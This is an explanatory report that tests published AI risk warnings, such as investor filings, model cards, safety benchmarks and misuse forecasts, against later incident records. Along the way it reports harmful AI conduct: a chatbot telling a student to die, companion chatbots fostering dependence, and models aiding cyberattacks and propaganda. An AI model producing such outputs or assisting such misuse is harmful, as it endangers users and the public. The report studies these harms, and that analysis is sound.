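Many harms would still go unreported. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that providers must report a violation of fundamental rights only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. A small employer's biased software might never meet that test. The duty also starts only once a provider knows of a possible incident, so a provider that never checks its software for bias may have nothing to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that regulators may struggle to apply the threshold for a serious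 incident consistently.

The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so adding the new reports to a news database would make the high-risk list look more accurate than it is. Suppose providers reported 400 incidents that journalists had missed. Adding them to the database's current 1,600 would raise the high-risk share from 26% to 41%, although the amount of harm had not changed. Regulators could avoid this by also collecting reports from a sample of companies whose systems are outside the high-risk tier.

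Regulators would ideally start collecting reports before the duties for Annex III systems take effect in December 2027, so that they have a baseline for judging any later fall in the lift.

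## Written risk statements compared with later incidents

Companies' written warnings are better evidence of whether they foresaw a harm than incident counts by legal tier, because many warnings are dated and the counts don't measure foresight. Companies on US stock markets must describe their main risks to investors every year, and many developers publish a note on a model's limits when they release it. Several research groups have compared such statements with incident records.

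### Warnings to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and misleading statements can lead to fines and lawsuits. *Whose Risks Count?* examines 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used an AI system involved in an incident. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the warnings and the incidents into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether its warnings covered that type of harm.

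Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how incidents were matched to risk statements. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned investors that January that its AI work might lead to "harmful content", so the risk type counted as disclosed. Also in November, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned of damage to the supply of news, and did not add a warning in its next filing.

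| | Type disclosed beforehand | Type not disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed in the next filing** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed in the next filing** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 45% of the incidents. The share was 62% for system failures, in which AI made errors, gave false information or came under attack. It was 1% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the news ecosystem and the concentration of power.

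The 45% figure is generous because a vague warning counted, and if an incident involved several companies, a warning from any one of them was enough. The rate also varied widely between companies. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents and Meta for 41%, while the 137 companies outside the top eight averaged 17%. Companies that only used an AI system had warned of the relevant type less often (24%) than companies that only supplied one (58%).

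### The shuffling test

A company that warns of every type of risk will usually have warned of whatever goes wrong. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers randomly swapped the risk types of each company's incidents in a given year, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Share disclosed beforehand | Observed | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
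| Harms to society at large | 1% | 29% |

Suppose, for example, that a company had six system failures and four cases of disinformation in a year, and had warned only of system failures. Its warnings covered all six failures and none of the disinformation, or 60% of incidents. Shuffling randomly reassigns the ten risk types among the incidents. Six of the types still match a warning, so the overall figure stays at 60%. But each incident now has a 60% chance of being assigned a type the company had warned of, whatever its original type, so the difference between the two groups disappears on average.

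In the real data, the observed difference is 61 percentage points. Shuffling leaves a difference of 25 points, because system failures happened more often at companies and in years with many warnings. The other 36 points must come from which harms the companies chose to mention. Comparing only the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident gives a similar difference, 52 points.

The matching figures of 45% are weak evidence about foresight because, as in the invented example, swapping types within one company and year hardly changes the total. The test would have given about 45% whether companies had foreseen their own problems or copied their warnings from each other. A test of foresight would swap the filings between companies instead. If Microsoft's incidents matched Meta's warnings as well as Microsoft's own, the warnings would contain little information about each company's particular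 dangers.

### Foresight or boilerplate

In 2022, 68% of incidents were of a type that companies never disclosed, either before or after the incident. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the timing of new disclosures suggests an explanation other than better foresight. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% of these new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. The number of companies in the study that disclosed a risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons rose from one at the end of 2022 to 45% of them by the third quarter of 2026.

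Companies with little connection to AI also reported it as a risk. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the 2024 reports, 26% of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description.

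Much of the wording in companies' risk warnings is general. *Whose Risks Count?* checked 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after they happened. The warning described the kind of harm in 89 of them, but in 43 of those it referred only to the company's AI as a whole or to a different system. When Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts in long conversations, for example, the matching warning was "AI algorithms may be flawed." Tesla, which had warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance system, accounted for 26 of the 46 specific matches.

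Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, applied a stricter test to company filings from the year after each of 307 incidents. They found general language about the same technology or kind of harm for 91% of the incidents, but language that matched both for only 27%. Companies described the incident itself in four cases (1.3%). This is compatible with the 45%, since a company can warn of a type of harm without ever acknowledging a case of it. The few incidents that companies described mostly had financial or legal consequences, including reported costs of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business.

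Boilerplate does not fully explain the new warnings. If companies had pasted in every known AI risk, they would have included harms to society, but these remained largely undisclosed. Companies had never disclosed the risk type for 99% of such harms before 2024, and the figure since then is 96%. Over the same period, the figure for discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society fell from 85% to 3%.

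*Whose Risks Count?* cites earlier studies in which companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, when companies began to warn of cyber risks regardless of their exposure. AI warnings may well be following the same pattern. A warning that every company gives, even if true, doesn't help readers decide which company or product needs attention first. Most of the fall from 68% to 26% therefore seems to reflect wider coverage by general warnings, though Tesla provides the clearest example of more useful ones.

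### Financial and impact materiality

SEC rules rest on **financial materiality**, under which a company must disclose a risk only if it matters to investors. Supporters of this approach argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under **impact materiality**, a company discloses risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. **Double materiality** requires companies to disclose both kinds of risk.

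The pattern of omissions fits financial materiality quite well. A system failure hurts the company that sells the system. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy violation can often complain or sue, and companies disclosed that type of risk, before or after the incident, in roughly four in ten of those cases. Nobody in particular can sue over a polluted news ecosystem. Fraud also fits, although it sounds like an obvious business risk. Companies never disclosed that type of risk in 42% of fraud cases. Most of these cases involved misuse by outsiders, such as scammers who ran deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

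Company size may also explain some omissions. In December 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon mentioned no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after the accident. It had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents. One such accident may be too small to affect an investor's decision about a company as large as Amazon. Or companies may have failed to disclose some incidents that did cost them money. The study recorded disclosures but not costs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

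The researchers conclude that investors' interests alone will not bring public harms into the record, and they favour adding impact materiality or larger fines for such harms. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose a dedicated section for AI incidents on the form companies use to report urgent news. This would improve the record of costly failures, but incidents would still have to be material to investors, so most harms to society would probably remain missing from it.

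Filings are a poor substitute for a product team's own ranking. A team at Google might have ranked harm to news publishers first, and the company's lawyers could still have left it out as immaterial. Lawyers also have a reason to include warnings that no engineer raised, since a warning may help the company if shareholders sue. A filing covers the whole company, usually without probabilities, so it doesn't rank the risks of individual products.

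The study's sample excludes OpenAI because the company had no filings to examine, even though it was involved in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, but only 8% of those they could match to a filing, partly because many reports of scams and deepfakes don't name the company whose AI the criminals used.

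### Misuse and slow harms in developers' and researchers' warnings

Developers, who are much closer to the technology, publish notes called model cards with their models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. They compared the risks mentioned in the cards with 967 risks from research and industry frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database up to January 2025.

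| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, against 27% of incidents) and models' technical failings (37% of mentions, against 24% of incidents). Together, these problems account for about half of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up another 15%, but developers rarely mentioned these or any other deliberate misuse.

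Only 64,116 of the cards behind the developers' column had a section on risks, and 54,448 of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions in the remaining cards, including copies, so a sentence about biased training data that developers copied into a thousand modified versions of one model counts a thousand times. The developer of a model that sorts customer reviews can also reasonably say nothing about deepfakes. A fairer test would compare cards for image, voice and video generators with incidents involving those tools. Even in those cards, the warnings may be too vague to help. One developer of a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a scam, a political fake or no harm.

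The difference between the researchers' 17% and the incidents' 22% is less certain, because people labelled the researchers' risks while a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, its label matched the human one 83% of the time, and its most common error was labelling a risk as malicious use when people had put it in another category. This error could explain some of the difference, but the gap between 4% and 22% is far too large to explain this way.

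Unemployment, inequality, environmental damage and other slow social harms made up 18% of the risks researchers described but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider the researchers forward-looking, because these harms take years to develop and seldom make the news. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers worried too much about these harms. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence such as employment records or data on electricity use, which a database of news stories doesn't contain.

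The study compares proportions and does not test dated predictions. Nobody had asked the developers or researchers what they expected to happen, and a risk that appears in ten frameworks is not necessarily ten times as likely as a risk that appears in one. Most of the incidents had already happened when Rao and colleagues downloaded the cards, so some developers could have read about them before writing the cards.

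A harm's share of incidents can change even when the number of incidents involving it does not. Suppose 22 of 100 incidents are malicious and 4 are slow social harms. If malicious incidents double and nothing else changes, they make up 36% of the new total of 122, and the social harms fall from 4% to 3%. Deepfakes and scams have kept spreading since January 2025, so an updated comparison would probably show a wider gap between developers' warnings and the news.

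### Harm to children and the coverage of safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. Choosing the tests means judging which dangers matter, much like writing a list of risks. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks miss most of the ways AI harms children. They examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which someone under 18 suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it, and assigned each a main cause.

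| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How companies or institutions designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Some cases show that harm depends on how an AI system is used as well as on how the model performs. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so testing its effects on users would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The model had failed, but the error became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted. A companion chatbot can pass a test of every individual reply and still make a teenager dependent on it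 over several weeks.

However, Jiao and colleagues did not run any benchmarks or check what existing ones cover, and their 59% is not the share of incidents that benchmarks would necessarily miss. For example, in 2023 Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classified this mainly as a product in the wrong setting rather than a defect in the model, but a benchmark with test messages from a 13-year-old could have caught it.

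The coders also found the categories hard to apply. Their agreement on causes was only 0.67, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had most trouble telling a breach of social norms from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing evidence on coverage, but for safety benchmarks in general. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 81% tested only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates.

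A pass rate also leaves out how often people ask for something dangerous. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused about 98% of test requests concerning self-harm and 95% of those involving hate. In real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hate 0.14%. Multiplying each failure rate by the share of requests gives about one bad answer on self-harm and seven on hate per 100,000 requests overall. A risk ranking would also have to account for severity, because one bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage than seven hateful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a system behaves in practice.

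Direct evidence about children is limited. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that most benchmarks assume adult users, although a few for children now exist. Kong used 13 education incidents to generate 65 unsafe requests and tested them on three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful messages. Each version missed about half. Most of the requests were about cheating at school, which is very different from what such filters are mainly built to detect, so the result is weak evidence about more serious harm.

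Kong's review of incidents may be more useful. Kong found that most of 90 cases involving children fell into categories that appeared in guidance from psychologists and child-safety groups. This guidance is too recent to count as a forecast of the older cases, but the overlap suggests that test builders could fill many of the gaps by reading what child-safety specialists have already written.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

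The comparisons of filings and of model cards both found that people who write about AI risk cover technical failure better than deliberate misuse or harm to the public. The incidents involving children also support this, if benchmarks are as narrow as Yu and colleagues found. But the three findings are not independent, because all three incident studies drew on the AI Incident Database.

The studies differ on how often technical failure causes harm. System failures made up 42% of the incidents at listed companies, model failings 24% of those that Rao and colleagues examined, and model failures 15% of those involving children. Much of the difference comes from the samples and definitions. For example, matching incidents to filings removes most scams, and the category of system failures includes false information, which Rao and colleagues counted separately. None of the three figures can be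 used as the share for AI incidents in general.

Model cards and company filings differ most on bias. Developers wrote about bias more than any other risk in the model cards of 2024, while listed companies had failed to disclose that type of risk for most discrimination incidents up to that point. This shows that it would be misleading to infer what AI developers were worried about from what companies told their shareholders. It doesn't prove that lawyers removed what engineers had written, because the cards and filings mostly come from different organisations.

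Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a form of overreliance, and how high a priority overreliance appears to be depends heavily on the source. Overreliance and loss of agency made up 0.6% of developers' mentions, 7% of researchers' risks and 2% of incidents up to January 2025. Overreliance or misleadingly human-like design was the main cause in 146, or 11%, of the incidents involving children. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly left overreliance on their chatbots out of their filings. A team assessing a companion chatbot from model cards and investor warnings would have had little reason to rank dependence near the top of its list, but much more reason if it had used the research literature and the incidents involving children.

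## Dated forecasts of AI misuse checked against events

Filings and model cards seldom include dated predictions, but some researchers have published forecasts of AI misuse, a few with probabilities and deadlines. The forecasts below mostly predicted the kind of harm well but were less accurate about its timing. Few contain enough detail to check whether they ranked the harms correctly.

### The 19 scenarios of 2018

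The best-known early attempt to forecast AI misuse came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described 19 ways people might attack others with AI: eight digital, five physical and six political. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, by February 2023. They did not rank the scenarios or give probabilities, and they warned that these were not "definitive forecasts" and that some were already happening on a small scale.

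The table sorts all 19 by how well publicly known cases match them in late 2026.

| Grade | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Occurred much as described (6) | Automated social engineering, such as tailored phishing; automated discovery of software flaws; more sophisticated automated hacking; automation of criminals' routine tasks, such as dealing with ransomware victims; state surveillance to suppress dissent; fake videos of political leaders |
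| Occurred in a looser form (5) | Choosing victims by machine learning; copying a company's model by querying it; terrorist use of commercial drones or autonomous vehicles; swarms of cooperating drones; automated influence campaigns |
| No clear public case of harm (3) | Poisoning the training data of consumer products; giving unskilled attackers physical abilities such as long-range sniping; disinformation personalised for voters in swing districts |
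| Too vague to grade (5) | Bots that imitate people to overwhelm a website; more damage per attacker; attacks further removed in time and space; flooding information channels with noise; manipulating what platforms show |

The digital scenarios matched events best. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much ransom to demand and write the notes. That November, it reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, including finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. By September 2026, the company thought that elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. This closely matches the central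 prediction of Brundage and colleagues that AI would let more people attack more targets more often. The wider rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn also fits their prediction.

Some forecasts match later events only loosely. In the 2018 scenario for copying a model, attackers inferred its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by sending it many inputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying its models, but a lab can train its own model to imitate another's answers without recovering any parameters. The influence scenario and the later case both involve automated influence, but their methods have little in common. In the scenario, software identified influential people whom a campaign could then bribe or mislead. The New York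 Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes Russian state media using Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent reporting, including false claims about an election in Moldova.

The vague scenarios can fit almost any event. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries. The operation could count towards two or three of the physical scenarios, because the attackers were far away and a small force did great damage. But a sceptic could exclude it, because each drone reportedly had its own human pilot, with software as a backup, and the attacker was a state at war.

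Timing is harder to grade because the five years applied to the technology, not its use. Brundage and colleagues also cited a forecast with a deadline, a survey at the Black Hat security conference, published in 2017, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. No well-documented case appeared in that time. That doesn't prove the respondents wrong because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators often can't tell whether an attack used AI, ordinary automation or human labour.

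### The 20 crimes ranked in London

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people for two days to rank crimes involving AI that might occur within the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (including police and defence) and seven from private companies. The results, published in 2020, describe 20 crimes, although the summary refers to 18 categories.

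Small groups rated each crime on four criteria:

- **Harm** to victims or society.
- **Criminal profit**, which includes any criminal aim, such as spreading terror.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Defeatability**, on which a high score meant that the crime would be hard to stop.

For each criterion, the groups placed crimes on a grid with room for only one at either extreme and four in the middle. This forced them to choose between threats, but it also meant that they could not call every crime dangerous, or every crime trivial. The organisers averaged the groups' ratings and combined them:

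threat = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents likelihood and the second represents impact. Suppose one crime scores −1 for likelihood and +4 for impact, where 0 is average, and another scores +0.5 on both. The first crime gets a ranking score of −1 and the second gets +0.5, so the milder but more feasible crime ranks higher. Ranking by expected harm might well reverse that order.

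Six crimes made the top group:

| Crime | Why the delegates rated it highly | Record since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or video impersonation | High on all four criteria, and first overall | Common in fraud |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Very harmful and achievable | No well-known attack |
| Tailored phishing | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop | Common |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Harmful, profitable and hard to defend against | Few known cases |
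| Large-scale blackmail | Profitable, with victims reluctant to come forward | Blackmail with AI-made images, but little sign of the mass searches of personal data that delegates imagined |
| AI-written fake news | Potential to influence elections | Common, with little evidence of large effects |

The top entry was a good choice. In March 2019, a month after the workshop, fraudsters took €220,000 from a British energy company by imitating its parent company's chief executive on the phone. The British company's insurer believed they had used AI to copy his voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The many deepfake incidents in the MIT tracker also support the choice. However, the delegates already had some evidence to draw on, because fake videos were circulating when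 they met and they discussed current news stories during the exercise.

The forecast that driverless vehicles would be used as weapons is the clearest miss so far. Terrorists still drive into crowds themselves, as one did in New Orleans in January 2025. A likely reason, found in the published results, is that a driverless attack requires overriding the car's safety systems, which makes it harder than an ordinary one. The delegates rated whether the crime was possible and how bad it would be, but they did not ask why an attacker would choose it over renting a van. Applying OpenAI's "net new" condition, which addresses a similar question, would have been useful here. The forecast could still come true, since its 15-year horizon runs to 2034 and self-driving cars are becoming more common.

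Delegates ranked cyberattacks that learn from experience in the middle group because they were less certain that criminals could carry them out. Given the evidence from 2025 and 2026, that ranking now looks too low.

The bottom group consisted of exploiting biased algorithms, small burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking and forged art or music, with forgery last. The organisers observed that delegates generally rated severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many. Stalking ranked low for this reason, though the organisers stressed that it can be extremely damaging.

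Low-ranked crimes have also occurred. AI-written fake reviews became enough of a problem that the US Federal Trade Commission included them in a 2024 ban. Examples of the top-ranked crimes are therefore little evidence that the ranking is correct. Confirming it would require total losses for each of the 20 crimes, and no police force or database records losses in these categories.

### Biological risk: models passed the test early

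In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first in general and then assuming that AI had reached various abilities.

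The median expert gave a baseline forecast of 0.3%. The forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve laboratory problems. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

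Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists' score on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so their forecast was wrong by at least five years.

By the experts' own reasoning, the risk for 2028 should then have been closer to 1.5%. But when the institute later asked 77 people a very similar question, after o3 had passed the test, the median answer was again 0.3%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the groups differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, they suggest that people's estimates of the risk if AI gained an ability are a poor guide to what they will believe once AI has it.

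### The laboratory trial: people expected too much

The later survey also showed an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 participants to predict the results of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial described earlier that tested novices with and without AI. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

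| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against using specialists.

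The forecasts of AI's effect were also less wrong than they look. The forecasters expected AI to raise success from 12% to 27%, or multiply it by about 2.3. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed, but the trial was too small to rule out the improvement they expected from AI.

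People therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. It is easy to confuse a test score with practical help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5% without it. That is a large improvement on the test that had alarmed the experts, but the novices did no laboratory work.

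A new trial could find a larger effect. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes. After learning the first result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but those figures could easily be too low.

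Neither survey's estimates of an epidemic will be easy to check. If 2028 passes without one, that would barely favour the 0.3% estimate over the 1.5% estimate, because the outcome had a 99.7% chance under the first and a 98.5% chance under the second. If an epidemic occurs, it may have nothing to do with AI, since Parry and colleagues included laboratory accidents.

Both surveys also focused heavily on novices, but some of the attempts seen so far came from people with more training. Ortutay reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicant may have had no harmful intent, but a trial with beginners can't show how much AI would help someone who already works in a laboratory.

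### Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters.

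Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
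| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt gave a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on such tests between 2021 and 2023. Only the AI experts had improved by the second year.

Both groups in the tournament expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical individual's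 and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not outperform the trend rule.

The tournament's most important result for ranking AI risks is that people's short-term accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophe by 2100. Specialists and superforecasters often disagree strongly about the chance of a catastrophe, and the organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would indicate whom to believe. The AI questions with known answers concerned progress, not misuse. Superforecasters' poor record on AI test scores is therefore a reason to distrust their forecasts of how soon AI will advance, but it doesn't show that they underestimate harm.

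### Elections in 2024: a possible false alarm

The World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024* in January 2024. The roughly 1,500 experts it surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The report linked the danger to AI tools that anyone could use and to elections, which were due that year in countries with about half the world's population.

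In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers who looked for large effects from AI fakes did not find them. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

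The strong version of the warning, that AI fakes would decide major elections in 2024, looks like a false alarm. Precautions by platforms and AI companies may have helped, but tools for making fakes were widely available, and other cheap ways to deceive people already worked.

The Forum's ranking is harder to refute because it covered all false information and rated the severity of the effects, not their likelihood. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. A defender of the ranking could count that case as a success, although AI fakes were not central to it.

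Experiments since then suggest that fake videos may have been the wrong method for the forecasters to worry about. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, none of which used fake videos. Conversations with AI models changed people's opinions more than reading a short AI-written message did.

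The same experiments are relevant to the 2018 scenario of disinformation personalised for each voter. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Training and instructions designed to make the models more persuasive had larger effects, but also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

The effect of persuasive chatbots on an election depends mostly on how many voters talk to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of voters talked to one and one in twenty of those changed their vote. That would shift 0.5% of all votes, enough to decide a very close election. If only one voter in a hundred talked to it, the shift at the same rate would be 0.05%. The one-in-twenty rate may itself be too high, since people change their minds about a policy more easily than about a party. A campaign would also have to get millions of people to talk to its chatbot.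 Forecasters could start improving on the 2024 warnings by estimating how many would agree to do so.

### How hindsight and vague wording raise the score

The success rate of the 2018 scenarios depends heavily on the grader's criteria. Counting every scenario that has come true in some form, plus those too vague to rule out, gives 16 successes out of 19, or 84%. Counting only close matches gives six, or 32%. One of those six, state surveillance, was already under way, as Chinese police had been using software to flag people in Xinjiang for investigation since about 2016. Of the other five, only the fake video of a leader has a well-known case from before February 2023. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Counting only that scenario gives a success rate of 5%.

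Predicting a broad kind of crime is also relatively easy. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* that completely new types of crime are very rare. Criminals mostly find new methods for old offences, such as stealing a car by intercepting the signal from its key. A forecast that "criminals will use AI for fraud" was almost certain to come true, because fraudsters quickly adopt any new means of communication. A useful forecast specifies the method, scale or date, which most lists leave out.

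Some forecasts on a long list will match events by luck. If 20 vague forecasts each have an independent 30% chance of matching some later event by coincidence, there is a 96% chance of at least three matches. An article written afterwards can describe only the matches.

Hindsight can make a broad forecast look more specific than it was. A person who already knows about the Arup fraud will read "audio or video impersonation" as a description of it, but in 2019 the phrase also covered calls to elderly parents from people impersonating their children, and fake videos of politicians. To reduce this problem, graders can write down what would count as a success before looking for cases. They can also check the same list against events from before it was published. If those earlier events already match a scenario, as they do for state surveillance, the scenario described the present and should not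 count as a prediction.

The laboratory trial avoided most of these problems. Parry and colleagues collected numerical forecasts of a defined outcome before anyone knew the result, so nobody could later claim that a forecast of 27% was right when the actual figure was 5.2%.

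## Harms from uses that had been ranked low

A ranking can also fail by giving a low rank to a use that later does serious harm. The cases below involve chatbots, fake sexual images and legal research. They were picked because something went wrong, so they can show why this happens but not how often. They are followed by a use that governments did rank high.

### Chatbots, self-harm and delusion

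Under the EU AI Act, the main requirement for an ordinary chatbot is that people be told they are talking to a machine. This helps those who might otherwise be fooled, but it does little for a lonely teenager who talks to a companion chatbot every night knowing that it is software.

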